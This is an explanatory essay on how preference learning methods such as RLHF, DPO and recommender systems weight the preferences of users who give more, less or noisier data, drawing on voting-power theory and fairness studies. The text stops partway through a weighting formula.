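# Whose preferences lose weight when preference learning discounts uncertain or thinly observed users

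## How many people's choices become one reward model

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning that trains systems on people's choices between options instead of a list of correct answers. Developers use it when nobody can write down what makes an output good but most people can pick the better of two. Examples include how a chat assistant should word a reply and which film a streaming service should put first. The choices usually come from many people and go into one system, and the arithmetic of training determines how much each person's choices count, whether or not anyone intended that weighting.

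The main method for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it in three steps. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions. They collect people's judgements of its responses and use them to train a reward model, which gives each response a score representing how much people prefer it. Then they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

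### Comparisons

A reward model is trained on comparisons, each a recorded judgement that one response is better than another. An annotator (a person, paid or volunteer, whose judgements serve as training data) reads a prompt and two responses and picks one. Some products also ask their users, the people the system serves, to choose; ChatGPT has at times shown two replies side by side. Lambert notes that some companies train on these choices while others only use them to evaluate models, and that the mix of human and AI judgements behind the latest models is unknown.

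*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two public datasets in which several annotators judged each pair of responses. In a typical pair, the prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and one response is 356 words long while the other is 53. Differences like this were the most common source of disagreement, contributing to 38% of the split pairs examined in one dataset and 44% in the other.

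Suppose 100 people each make one comparison between a short reply and a detailed one. Eighty prefer the short reply and 20 prefer the detailed one.

The training dataset is a list of triples, each containing a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, but not who made the choice. Some datasets also keep worker IDs, which show that a large dataset can come from few people. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) used summarisation data in which 53 workers had supplied about 93,000 training comparisons, or some 1,750 each on average. Reward models are usually trained on everyone's comparisons pooled together, so each comparison counts once, whoever made it.

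### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn choices into scores, developers need a rule that links the two. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo worked out for chess players in 1928 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered in 1952. It gives the chance that a person prefers response a to response b as

P(a over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(a) and r(b) are the two scores and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it.

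*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the logistic formula from a model of a chooser who perceives each option's true score plus a random disturbance and picks the option with the higher total. The formula follows exactly if the disturbances are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve. For a single chooser, this is a reasonable model of wavering. When many people's choices are pooled, however, each option has the same true score for everyone, so the model treats differences between people as random disturbance. Shashidhar and colleagues explicitly state the assumption that everyone has the same preference between any two responses.

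Training adjusts the scores until the recorded choices become as probable as possible. In practice it minimises a loss, the average over all comparisons of

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is small when the chosen response already scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is wrong.

For a single pair the answer comes out by hand. Let p be the share of comparisons that favour a, and let g be the gap r(a) − r(b). The average loss is −p log σ(g) − (1 − p) log σ(−g), and its slope with respect to g is σ(g) − p. The slope is zero when σ(g) = p, which means

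g = log(p/(1 − p)).

If 80 of 100 comparisons favor the short reply, the gap is log(0.8/0.2) = log 4, about 1.39. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this case by training a reward model on one pair with a fifth of the comparisons going the other way. The model's predicted preference settled at 0.8.

Each of the 100 people has the same data weight here, which is the sum of the multipliers that their comparisons receive in training. They also have nearly the same influence, which is how much the learned reward would change if one person's answers were different. The reward gap would be 1.45 if one of the 20 had chosen the short reply, and 1.32 if one of the 80 had chosen the detailed reply.

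But p is a share of comparisons, not of people. If each of the 80 had answered twice and each of the 20 once, p would be 160/180 and the gap log 8, about 2.08, even though the 100 people and their preferences were the same. A similar imbalance can arise between prompts. OpenAI's InstructGPT team had annotators rank four to nine responses to each prompt, producing 6 to 36 comparisons, and Lambert explains that the team averaged these so that prompts with more responses did not dominate. The standard loss makes no such correction for people who contribute more comparisons.

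A real reward model is messier than the one-pair sum. It is a neural network that scores responses to many thousands of prompts with one set of parameters, and it rarely meets the same pair often enough to learn p for that pair. Zhang and colleagues found the consequence. Where annotators had split, their Bradley–Terry models still predicted gaps much like those for pairs on which annotators agreed, even when training included every annotator's label. (Many developers do not include every label. They take a majority vote on each pair first, which would turn 80 against 20 into a unanimous verdict before training began.)

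In the classical setting, where the list of items is fixed, the only information a Bradley-Terry fit needs from the results is how many times each item won, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023). The fit ignores who cast each vote, so pooled training in effect ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule based on how often each option beats the others.

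### From scores to behaviour

The last step pushes the language model towards high-scoring responses without letting it drift too far from where it started. Formally, training maximises the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The solution has a simple form:

π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β),

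where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving response y and π(y) is the new one. A small β lets the reward dominate.

If the starting model is equally likely to give the short reply and the detailed one, the gap of log 4 makes the short reply 4^(1/β) times as likely as the other. At β = 1 the ratio is four to one, so the model gives detailed replies a fifth of the time, in line with the votes. At β = 0.5 it is sixteen to one, and at β = 0.1 it is about a million to one, so the 20 people who wanted detail almost never get it. A system that generates several candidates and returns the highest-scoring one would drop the detailed reply altogether, for any gap above zero. People can therefore have equal data weight in the reward model and still get very unequal results because of how the system uses the scores to choose replies.

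Many developers now skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). They turned the formula above around, so that the reward becomes β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only differences between scores, so that extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss written directly in the language model's own probabilities:

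−log σ(β log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))).

For a single pair, DPO has the same optimum as before. The 80/20 example gives an implied gap of log 4 and the same odds as before at each β. Most of what is true of how reward models weight people is therefore also true of DPO.

### Recommender systems

Much of the evidence on who loses weight comes from recommender systems, which keep long records of individual users. A film recommender's records form a table with a row for each user and a column for each film, and nearly all of it is blank. Matrix factorization fills in the blanks by giving every user and every film a short list of numbers. To predict a rating, it starts from the overall average, adds an offset for the user and one for the film, and then adds the products of the matching entries in the two lists. Training picks the numbers that minimise the squared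 error on the known ratings, plus a penalty on large entries. When the data are clicks instead of ratings, a click counts as a sign of interest and the absence of a click as weak evidence against it. Unlike a pooled reward model, this method gives each user a separate set of numbers. But all users share the films' numbers, and people who rate many films influence those most. For someone who has rated three films, the penalty keeps the personal numbers close to zero and the predictions close to average.

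### Noise, disagreement and lack of data

The 20 comparisons in favour of the detailed reply could also come from people who prefer short ones. Suppose all 100 people prefer short replies, but 60 answer with care and 40 click at random. About 20 of the random clicks land on the detailed reply, so the dataset again holds 80 comparisons against 20, and the fitted gap is still log 4. Here the 20 comparisons are noise, meaning errors and careless answers. In the original example they are disagreement, a stable difference between people's preferences that more data does not remove.

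Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more data would reduce it. If one response is preferred in 4 of 5 comparisons, the estimated reward gap is log 4, the same as if it were preferred in 80 of 100. But the standard error is about 1.12 with 5 comparisons and 0.25 with 100.

Asking the same person twice helps to tell noise from disagreement, since someone who wants detail will tend to pick the more detailed answer again, while someone clicking at random will do so only half the time. But the test is imperfect. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cite a study of four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write that some answers reflect no preference, and that people construct others on the spot from whatever the question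 brings to mind.

It is unclear how much of the dissent in real datasets is noise. Wang and colleagues estimate that 20% to 40% of the comparisons in a typical dataset are noisy. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in over 30% of examples. They read samples of these and attributed most of the divergence to taste or unclear prompts, while errors in the responses played a part in 14% of the split pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. This sorting required judgement, and the three authors who did it agreed with one another only moderately. The two teams' overall estimates are similar, and some of what one team counts as noise the other would probably count as taste.

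Wang and colleagues treat disagreement as noise. They assume, as they say is standard, that everyone has the same true preference on each pair, and they derive a corrected loss that recovers it. With the noise rate set at 20%, their correction raises the gap in the running example from log 4 to infinity. This is correct if the 20 people misclicked, but if they meant what they chose, the correction discards their preferences.

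### Why engineers discount bad data

Engineers have good reason to want this kind of correction. Xu and Jurgens report that some annotators pick whatever labels bring in the most pay for the least effort. Even teams that value variety exclude some workers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's researchers did not filter workers by agreement in their 2022 work, but did ban a small number who supplied very poor data.

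Honest annotators can make mistakes too. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose one AI response from each pair and justify their choices. On some trials, Wu secretly showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice in 91% of 200 such trials.

Bad labels do measurable harm. When Wang and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a dialogue dataset, the win rate against the starting model fell from 80.0% to 69.7% for responses picked by a standard reward model, and from 85.4% to 69.8% for DPO. The damage grows faster as noise rises. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) found that adding ten points of noise lowered performance by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when noise was above 40%. The damage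 is also easy to miss. In Wu's tests, flipping between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the gap between chosen and rejected responses, yet a 10% flip rate lowered the usual accuracy measure by less than one point.

Every flipped label in these experiments is a deliberate error, so the results show that errors do harm, but not whether sincere dissent does. In one of Wu's results, flipping 30% of labels nearly destroyed the reward signal when the flips fell on the closest pairs, but left it largely intact when they fell on the clearest ones. Careful people presumably also differ most on close pairs, so a filter aimed at the most harmful errors will tend to catch sincere dissent too.

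### Where weight can be lost

A person's preferences can lose weight at several points in training and using a reward model. The training loss adds up comparisons, so someone who supplies few of them affects the result less than someone who supplies many. Where a system estimates each person's preferences separately, shrinkage pulls the estimate for a person with little data toward the population average. Reliability scores, which estimate how far each annotator's answers can be trusted, can be used to reduce or remove a person's whole contribution. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026) repeatedly drops the lowest-scoring worker until the rest agree well enough, then weights those who remain by estimated competence. This approach goes back to Dawid and Skene (1979). Other methods weight individual comparisons, so that a choice counts for less if it conflicts with what the model already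 predicts, whoever made it. When the system picks a response, a penalty on uncertain rewards can lower the scores of responses that only people with little data would have liked.

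## What it means for a person's preferences to be discounted

In the 80/20 example every comparison has the same data weight, yet a system that always returns the top-scoring reply never gives the 20 people what they asked for. Saying that the system "suppresses" their preferences is ambiguous, because some writers use that word for very different processes. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), for example, applies it to both majority voting and averaging. A majority vote on each pair before training erases the 20 comparisons, while averaging keeps them at full weight but leaves them outnumbered. People whose answers were erased can ask to have them restored, but people who were only outnumbered need a different complaint, because their answers were already counted in full.

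### Four conditions

A person has low data weight if they made fewer comparisons than other people or if the system gives theirs less weight. They have low influence if changing their answers would affect the learned reward or the chosen response less than changing someone else's would. They are outvoted if their answers count in full but more people want something else. They are badly served if the responses they get are poor by their own standards, whatever the cause. Strictly speaking, only low data weight and low influence are discounts.

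Calling someone "badly served" requires a baseline. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) compares what a person gets from the system with what they would get if it picked between the two options at random. If the detailed reply is worth one unit more than the short one to one of the 20, a coin toss would give her, on average, half a unit more than the short reply would. A model that gives the detailed reply a fifth of the time leaves her 0.3 units below that baseline, and a model that never gives it leaves her 0.5 below.

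The team estimated the preferences of 2,387 annotators from their own comparisons of chatbot responses, then applied this measure to them. Training the model on pooled data left some annotators worse off than random choice would have, as did a rule that maximises average benefit. A rule that gives everybody an equal chance of deciding each question also left some worse off, so equal weight doesn't guarantee that everyone does at least as well as under random choice.

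Wojtowicz and colleagues also interpret an annotator's data weight as the odds of being drawn in a lottery. For each question, the lottery draws one annotator and follows that person's choice, so someone who supplied a tenth of the comparisons on a question decides it a tenth of the time. Under the paper's assumptions, which include that training questions match the ones the system will face, pooled training benefits and harms people exactly as this lottery would. The equivalence holds only while the model reproduces the split in the data, as it does in the running example at β = 1.

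### Measuring influence

Let D be everyone's recorded answers, and let D′ be the same record with one person's answers replaced and everyone else's left alone. Let g(D) be the reward gap that training produces from D. The person's influence on the reward is the largest value of

|g(D′) − g(D)|

over all the answers they could have given to the same questions.

A user who made only one comparison has only one other answer she could have given. In the running example, if one of the 20 switches her answer, the gap moves from log(80/20) to log(81/19), so her influence is 0.064, compared with 0.061 for one of the 80. If the system gave the minority member's comparison half weight, her influence would fall to 0.032.

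How much one person's preference affects the response depends on how the system chooses a reply. At β = 1, one person's switch from detailed to short lowers the share of detailed replies from 20% to 19%. At β = 0.1, the same switch lowers it from about one in a million to one in two million. If the system always returns the top-scoring reply, one person switching in either direction changes nothing. The detailed reply would come out ahead only if at least 31 of the 80 people who prefer short replies switched.

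A user's influence on the response can also be completely out of proportion to their weight in the data. The Mathematics Democracy Institute gives the example of a parliament in which three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 seats. Any two of them make a majority, so the party with 2% of the seats has as much power as the others. Similarly, if three users supply 49, 49 and 2 comparisons of the same two replies, and no user changes their answer, all three have equal power over which reply ranks higher. The user with two comparisons still has far less influence on the size of the reward gap.

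A person's influence can also be defined as what would change if they had never taken part. Wojtowicz and colleagues use this definition to measure how one annotator's participation affects the others. In the running example, removing one of the 20 raises the gap by 0.051, while removing one of the 80 lowers it by only 0.013. The model already gives the short reply an 80% chance of winning, so one more vote for it adds little, and a vote against it has about four times the effect.

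This does not mean that minority members have four times the power. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) show how engineers can use this kind of number. For each comparison, they estimate how slightly increasing its weight would change a reward model's error on a separate set of trusted comparisons, and they flag the ones that would raise the error. In one test, they altered 6.56% of the labels in a training set of 15,000 to favour longer responses. Using trusted comparisons in which the concise response had won, their method was better at finding the altered labels than the alternatives they tried.

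With those trusted comparisons, the method would probably flag the 20 people who sincerely want detail. Min and colleagues also ran it on unaltered data, where human reviewers judged only 47 of 100 flagged comparisons to be mislabelled. Strong influence on the model can thus become a reason to delete someone's answers. The effect of a switch is a better measure of a person's say because it treats both sides alike.

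The definition holds everyone else's answers fixed, which needs defending because tastes come in clusters. The 20 may all want detail because they are all new to a subject. If one of them had wanted short replies, that might have been because none of them was new to it, and the others would then have switched too. Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, reject measuring a person's power by letting other things vary in this way. They imagine a man who prays for rain only on mornings when the forecast predicts it, and always on those mornings. He has no power over the weather, even though if he had not prayed, the forecast would have been dry and the afternoon probably would have been dry too.

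### Power and luck

Political theorists have long argued over whether people who usually get their way are powerful or just agree with those who are. Brian Barry's 1980 article "Is it better to be powerful or lucky?" made the distinction precise. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, quote his definition of luck as "the probability of getting what you want without trying". Decisiveness is how much that probability rises if you try. Success, the overall chance of getting what you want, is the sum of luck and decisiveness.

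*Success versus decisiveness* (2004) restates this for voting. Your success is the chance that the result matches your vote. It equals the chance that the result matches and your vote was crucial, plus the chance that it matches and your vote was not crucial, which is luck. If a system always returns the top-scoring reply in the 80/20 example, each of the 80 has a success of 1 and each of the 20 has a success of 0. Nobody is decisive, so the whole difference is due to luck.

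Success and decisiveness are easy to confuse because in one special case each determines the other. If 101 people vote by tossing coins, each is decisive about 8% of the time and successful about 54% of the time, which is (1 + 0.08)/2. *Success versus decisiveness* proves that this formula holds for every voting rule only if all patterns of votes are equally likely. Real preferences cluster, so a developer who has equalised influence has learned very little about who is satisfied.

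A voter who usually loses can even be decisive more often than one who usually wins. In an example from Ingham and Kolodny, voter 1 usually stands alone against four others, including voter 5, but sometimes two of the others join her and she wins three to two. Suppose this happens in 30% of votes and voter 5 is never one of the two. Voter 1 then loses 70% of the time and is decisive in the other 30%, while voter 5 wins 70% of the time and is never decisive.

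Barry's "power" depends on how many unfavourable distributions of other people's preferences a person could overcome, so someone can have power without being decisive in a particular vote. By this standard, all 100 people in the running example have equal power, because the rule would treat any of them the same way if the others' views changed. Halving one person's data weight reduces their power even if no current reply changes.

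The political theorist Arash Abizadeh objects to treating people as powerless whenever they are not decisive. *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?*, which presents his alternative measure, compares a lopsided vote to two assassins who shoot a victim at the same moment. Neither shot was necessary, but both assassins helped cause the death. Likewise, each of the 80 helped the short reply win. The objection is sound for the final choice, but it matters less for the reward gap, because each of the 100 comparisons moves that gap a little.

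The word "luck" can also mislead. Lukes and Haglund argue that chance alone cannot plausibly explain why some people's interests match the outcome year after year, and that calling it luck hides the choices behind it. Preference learning supports their argument, because the 80 are in the majority partly as a result of whom the developer recruited and which questions it asked. A different pool might have reversed the numbers.

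### Four hard cases

The table applies these distinctions to four people. The system returns the top-scoring reply, and influence means influence on the reward.

| Person | Data weight | Influence | Outvoted? | Badly served? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants short replies; the system discards her answers | None | None | No | No |
| Wants detail; her answers count in full, and she always loses | Full | Same as others | Yes | Yes |
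| Wants detail but has given no answers; the system assumes she is average | None | None | No | Yes |
| Wants detail; the system wrongly guesses that she wants short replies and counts her once | Full, for the guess | None through her own answers | No | Yes |

The woman whose answers the system discards is lucky in Barry's sense. Van den Brink and Steffen (2012), in *On the Measurement of Success and Satisfaction*, distinguish action luck from brute good luck. A person has action luck if they acted for a result and got it, but weren't crucial to it. They have brute good luck if they got what they wanted without acting at all, like someone lying on a beach when a seagull drops a diamond in their lap. The 80 have action luck, but the woman has brute good luck because the system never counted her answers. A satisfaction survey wouldn't reveal the problem, which would appear only if her tastes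 changed and the replies didn't follow.

The woman who always loses may have a serious complaint even though she has as much power as anyone else. Ingham and Kolodny describe a society in which 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 black voters vote repeatedly on white supremacy, with every vote counting equally. The black voters plainly have an objection, but Ingham and Kolodny doubt that it can be a lack of individual voting power. They mention other possible objections, such as the oppression that the winning policy brings. The stakes in a chatbot's style are far lower, but giving one person's preferences more weight would still be the wrong remedy if the real problem is that everybody gets the same reply.

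When a system assumes that a person who did not answer has average preferences, including them leaves the average unchanged. In practice, the people who did answer determine the preferences it assigns them.

Guessing a user's preference wrongly hurts her more than leaving her out. If the system leaves the fourth woman out, the gap in favour of short replies stays at log(80/20), or 1.386. Counting her correctly would lower the gap to log(80/21), or 1.338, but wrongly counting her as preferring short replies raises it to log(81/20), or 1.399. A developer could still truthfully report that it had counted every user exactly once.

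### Discounting evidence and discounting a person

Engineers who give less weight to sparse or careless answers can argue that they are discounting weak evidence about a person, not the person. Similarly, when a census office cannot read an entry on a form, it estimates the entry from other information and still counts the household as one household.

The defence is easiest to assess in a system that estimates each person's preferences separately and then picks the response y with the highest average,

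(1/N) Σᵢ ûᵢ(y),

where N is the number of people and ûᵢ(y) is the estimated value of y to person i. A discount can enter this formula at two points. The system can rely less on a person's own answers when it calculates ûᵢ, which discounts the evidence. Or it can give that person less than 1/N of the average, which discounts the person.

The defence holds only if each person keeps the full 1/N weight and the guess that replaces their missing evidence is unbiased for people like them. An unbiased guess can be wrong about any individual, but it is too high for some and too low for others, so the group's preferences are still represented correctly in the average. If people who answer few questions want more detail than the rest, and the system's guess for them is what users want overall, the guesses will be consistently too low. These people will still have full weight in the average, but the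 preferences counted as theirs will be based on other people's.

Even a sound defence of discounting shows only that the system is not biased against people like a given user. That user may still get poor replies, and has little influence until they supply more data.

A pooled reward model cannot treat a person's answers as less reliable without also making that person count for less, because its training loss uses one data weight for both. Equal data weights do not guarantee people an equal share of the average either. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that standard methods such as DPO do not maximise the average reward across users.

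Suppose a short reply is better by 1 unit for 80 people, and a detailed reply is better by 5 units for the other 20. On average, the detailed reply is better by 0.2 units. But if everyone chooses as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, about 59% of the comparisons favour the short reply, and a single model fitted to everyone's comparisons puts it ahead by 0.35. The 20 people's preference is five times as strong, but each person's comparison counts only once, however strong the preference.

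The defence also assumes that people's answers are evidence. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes cases where annotators matter for what they say from cases where they matter for who they are. If a developer asks whether a reply contains a factual error, it can reasonably trust some annotators more than others, since nobody has a right to have their answer accepted. If it recruits a representative group to decide how the system should behave, their answers are more like votes, which count equally however confident the voter is.

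Annotators can have a third role, applying the designers' own preferences to new cases. OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers described their work this way. This role gives annotators no say of their own, so they lose none when the designers overrule them, but the model may still work poorly for users who share the annotators' tastes. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* warns against mixing the roles, as when a developer presents its annotators as independent judges or representatives of the public but keeps much of the control itself.

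### Minority, low-activity and atypical users

These distinctions matter because different users' preferences might lose weight in each case. One of the 20 users in the minority may have made a thousand comparisons, so the system can estimate her preferences precisely, but the majority still outvotes her. A low-activity user may want exactly what most people want, so assuming she is average serves her well, though it gives her no influence.

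An atypical user may share each of her preferences with many people. Suppose that most people who like detail also like formal language, and most people who like short replies also like casual language. Someone who wants detailed, casual replies agrees with many people about length and many others about tone, but with hardly anyone about both. A system that sorts users into a few types will misclassify her no matter how much data she provides.

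The problems compound for a low-activity user with minority tastes, because the system's guess about their preferences is likely to be wrong and there is little data to correct it. How often this happens has to be measured, and it can differ from one system to another.

It is harder to say whether a minority user has a better claim to extra weight than an atypical one. Abizadeh would compensate persistent minorities that arise from social structures such as race, language or class, but not people with unusual politics, such as libertarians or Bolsheviks, who are also outnumbered every time. Ingham and Kolodny reply that no measure of individual voting power supports this distinction, because any valid argument that one group lacks power applies equally to the other. Treating the two groups differently has to be justified by something other than influence, such as a history of oppression or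 how much is at stake for them.

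## People who give more data count for more

Pooling counts every comparison once, so a person's data weight is the number of comparisons they made. If the people who answer most want something different from the rest, they can decide the result even when they are a minority.

### A majority that loses

Suppose 100 people compare replies of two kinds, A and B, and always choose the kind they prefer. Sixty prefer B and make 2 comparisons each, while forty prefer A and make 10 each. A wins 400 comparisons and B wins 120, so A wins 77% of the time. The fitted reward gap is log(400/120), about 1.20 in favour of A, and a system that returns the top-scoring reply will always return A. Counting each person once would put B ahead by log(60/40), about 0.41.

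The 60 who want B are the majority, but they lose because their data weight is low. If one of the 40 had given the opposite answer every time, the gap would have shrunk by 0.105, compared with a change of only 0.022 if one of the 60 had done so. Nobody could spot the problem from the training data, because 520 comparisons without names look just like the answers of 520 people, 400 of whom prefer A.

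A modest difference in activity can be enough. A group that makes up a share m of the people wins if its members make, on average, more than (1 − m)/m times as many comparisons as everyone else. That threshold is 1.5 times for a group of 40%, 3 times for 25%, and 19 times for 5%.

This arithmetic assumes that both groups answer the same kinds of question. If the heavy contributors mostly judge replies about programming and the others mostly judge replies about cooking, the extra data increases the heavy contributors' influence over programming much more than their influence over cooking.

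### How uneven contributions are

It is hard to check how often this happens in language model training. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) notes that the well-known datasets of varied human feedback typically don't include both annotator identifiers and several people's labels for each item. Often one can work out only the average number of labels per person. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, a dataset with four judgements on each of 10,461 pairs of responses. Its 227 annotators made an average of about 184 judgements each. The summarisation dataset described earlier averaged 1,750 comparisons per worker. Neither average shows how much more the busiest annotators contributed than the rest.

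How much a person counts can also depend on how developers process the answers. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations between people and chatbots, raters give each of several responses a score. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) turned every difference in score into a comparison, which produced 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 raters, an average of about 41 each. A rater who gives four responses four different scores contributes six comparisons, while one who gives all four the same score contributes none, although both rated the same number of responses.

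Publicity also affects who contributes data. The OpenAssistant project collected 461,292 quality ratings for messages in 35 languages, but most of the messages are in English or Spanish. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) attributes the large amount of Spanish to publicity from prominent figures in the Spanish machine learning community.

Recommender logs record each user's actions, so researchers can directly measure how much data each user supplies. In *On User-side Fairness in Negative Sampling for Recommender Systems*, Xuan, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) sorted the users of four services into quarters by activity and calculated each quarter's share of the data.

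| Dataset | Least active quarter | Second | Third | Most active quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 5% | 10% | 21% | 64% |
| Amazon Beauty | 12% | 16% | 21% | 51% |
| Book Crossing | 3% | 5% | 11% | 80% |
| Pinterest | 19% | 21% | 25% | 35% |

In three of the four datasets, the most active quarter of users supplied more than half the data. If a developer pooled the records in each dataset, and that quarter wanted one thing while everyone else wanted another, the quarter's preference would win in those three datasets and lose in the fourth, Pinterest.

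These figures probably understate the problem, because researchers often remove the least active users before their analysis. The Amazon data include only users with at least five interactions. In *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness*, Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson (2021) dropped everyone on the music service Last.fm who had listened to 40 or fewer artists, about a tenth of the users.

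Their study also shows who the low-activity users are. They divided Last.fm listeners into seven groups by usage. Among listeners aged 34 and over, 24% were in the lightest group and 9% in the heaviest. Among those aged 19 and 20, 8% were in the lightest and 18% in the heaviest. Women were also less likely than men to be in the heaviest group, by 11% to 16%. A system that weights people by how much they listen would therefore shift influence from older listeners to younger ones and, less strongly, from women to men, without using anyone's age or gender.

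### What active users get

In *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) set up a comparison that later researchers have reused. They took Amazon data for beauty products, groceries and health products, and labelled the 5% of users with the most interactions as advantaged and the other 95% as disadvantaged. They trained four recommenders and tested how highly each ranked items a user had chosen when these were mixed with 100 items the user had not chosen. One of their two measures, NDCG, is given here on a scale from 0 to 100 and is higher when the chosen items are nearer the top of a list of ten.

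In all twelve combinations of dataset and recommender, NDCG was 18 to 32 points higher for active users than for the rest. The widest gap was for a neural recommender on groceries, which scored 68 for active users and 36 for the rest. The other measure, F1, exaggerates the difference because its maximum depends on how many correct items a user has. For a list of ten, the maximum is 18 out of 100 for a user with one correct item and 100 for a user with ten.

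To narrow the gap, they re-ranked the results. Their method picks ten items from a longer list for each user, maximizing the total predicted preference while keeping the difference between the two groups under a limit. For the neural recommender on groceries, the gap fell from 32 points to 11, and the average over all users rose slightly, from 38.9 to 40.1. But most of the narrowing came from active users, whose score fell by 18 points, while everyone else's rose by 3. Re-ranking also doesn't change the trained recommender, so it gives inactive users no more influence than before.

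*CPFair* (Naghiaei, Rahmani and Deldjoo, 2022) used the same 5% cut-off on eight datasets and tested four recommenders, only one of which was in the earlier study. In the two datasets with full results, active users' scores were 1.2 to 2.7 times those of inactive users. The ratio varied widely by algorithm. On Gowalla, a record of places people visited, it was 1.2 for one recommender and 2.0 for another.

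When some users supply much more data than others, they seem to get better recommendations. Xuan and colleagues found that the most active quarter of users got recommendations up to 60% better than average on the three datasets where that quarter supplied most of the data. On Pinterest, where contributions were most even, all four quarters got nearly equal results. Four datasets are too few to rule out other explanations.

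They also found that ordinary tuning can widen the gap. Their recommenders learn by contrasting each item a user chose with items the user did not choose. Using more contrasts per chosen item usually raised average accuracy, so a developer tuning for the average would pick the higher number, but it often made recommendations worse for the least active quarter of users. When the team set the number separately for each quarter, accuracy for the worst-off quarter rose by 2% to 6% compared with using one setting for everyone, and average accuracy rose too.

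Neophytou and colleagues found that recommendation accuracy rose with usage on both Last.fm and MovieLens, and that usage predicted accuracy better than age, gender or country did. The U-shaped curve in their Last.fm results relates accuracy to the popularity of a listener's favourite artists, not to how much the person listens. They warn that cause and effect may run the other way, since people who get poor recommendations may stop using a service. However, Xuan and colleagues cite a study in which users with long histories got worse recommendations, while recent activity helped.

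### Unusual users are often heavy users

In *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations*, Liu, Weis and colleagues (2026) used data on place visits, business reviews and book reviews to test whether people with unusual tastes are also the ones with little data. They called users "niche" if the items they chose were less popular, on average, than the median user's, and "power" users if they were more active than the median.

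Between 46% and 53% of niche users were also power users, so unusual tastes barely predict whether someone is in the more active half. The most active niche users were also more active than the most active mainstream users. To check whether this was chance, the team randomly swapped items between users while keeping each user's activity and each item's popularity fixed. All three real datasets had more niche power users than the shuffled ones.

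Heavy users with niche tastes made up about a quarter of all users but supplied 39% to 45% of the data. A developer who gave heavy users less weight to protect minority tastes would therefore reduce the influence of many of the people who have those tastes.

Heavy users' data can also help other people. Liu and colleagues trained a recommender on a fixed random fifth of users, then added data from one type of user at a time and measured the change in accuracy for the original fifth. Adding niche power users helped most on all three datasets, while adding light users with mainstream tastes often helped least. So having little influence may not be a disadvantage if the people with more influence share your tastes, or at least give the system useful information about what you like. In the 60/40 example, however, the people with more influence have the opposite tastes.

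### Is the gap unfair?

One could object that none of this is unfair, because a recommender has more evidence about people who use it more and so should make better predictions for them. A user who has rated three films can get better recommendations by rating more. Li and colleagues define fairness as equal average accuracy for the two groups, but it isn't clear why anyone is owed that. The problem is common in this field. Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in Recommender Systems*, reviewed more than 160 publications and found that most did not make clear which moral claim they were addressing or who was making it.

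The objection is right about service quality, but it doesn't settle the question of influence. In matrix factorization, a longer history improves a person's own numbers without making anyone else's worse, but it also gives that person more influence over the films' numbers, which everyone shares. If heavy users dominate the films' numbers, light users may get worse recommendations than their own three ratings would allow.

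One way to separate the two effects is to change how much each group counts in training while leaving each user's history unchanged. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *InitGen*, report a test of this kind on Xiaobu, an assistant on OPPO phones that has more than 150 million monthly users. When someone opens Xiaobu, a language model suggests things they might want to ask, based on their past activity. The developers train the model on whether people click the suggestions. Active users click more often, so they supply a disproportionate share of the positive examples. In the test, people with above-average click rates saw 23% of the suggestions but made 43% of the clicks.

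The developers sort users into groups by activity and give each group's records the weight

σ(average click rate − group's click rate) + 0.5,

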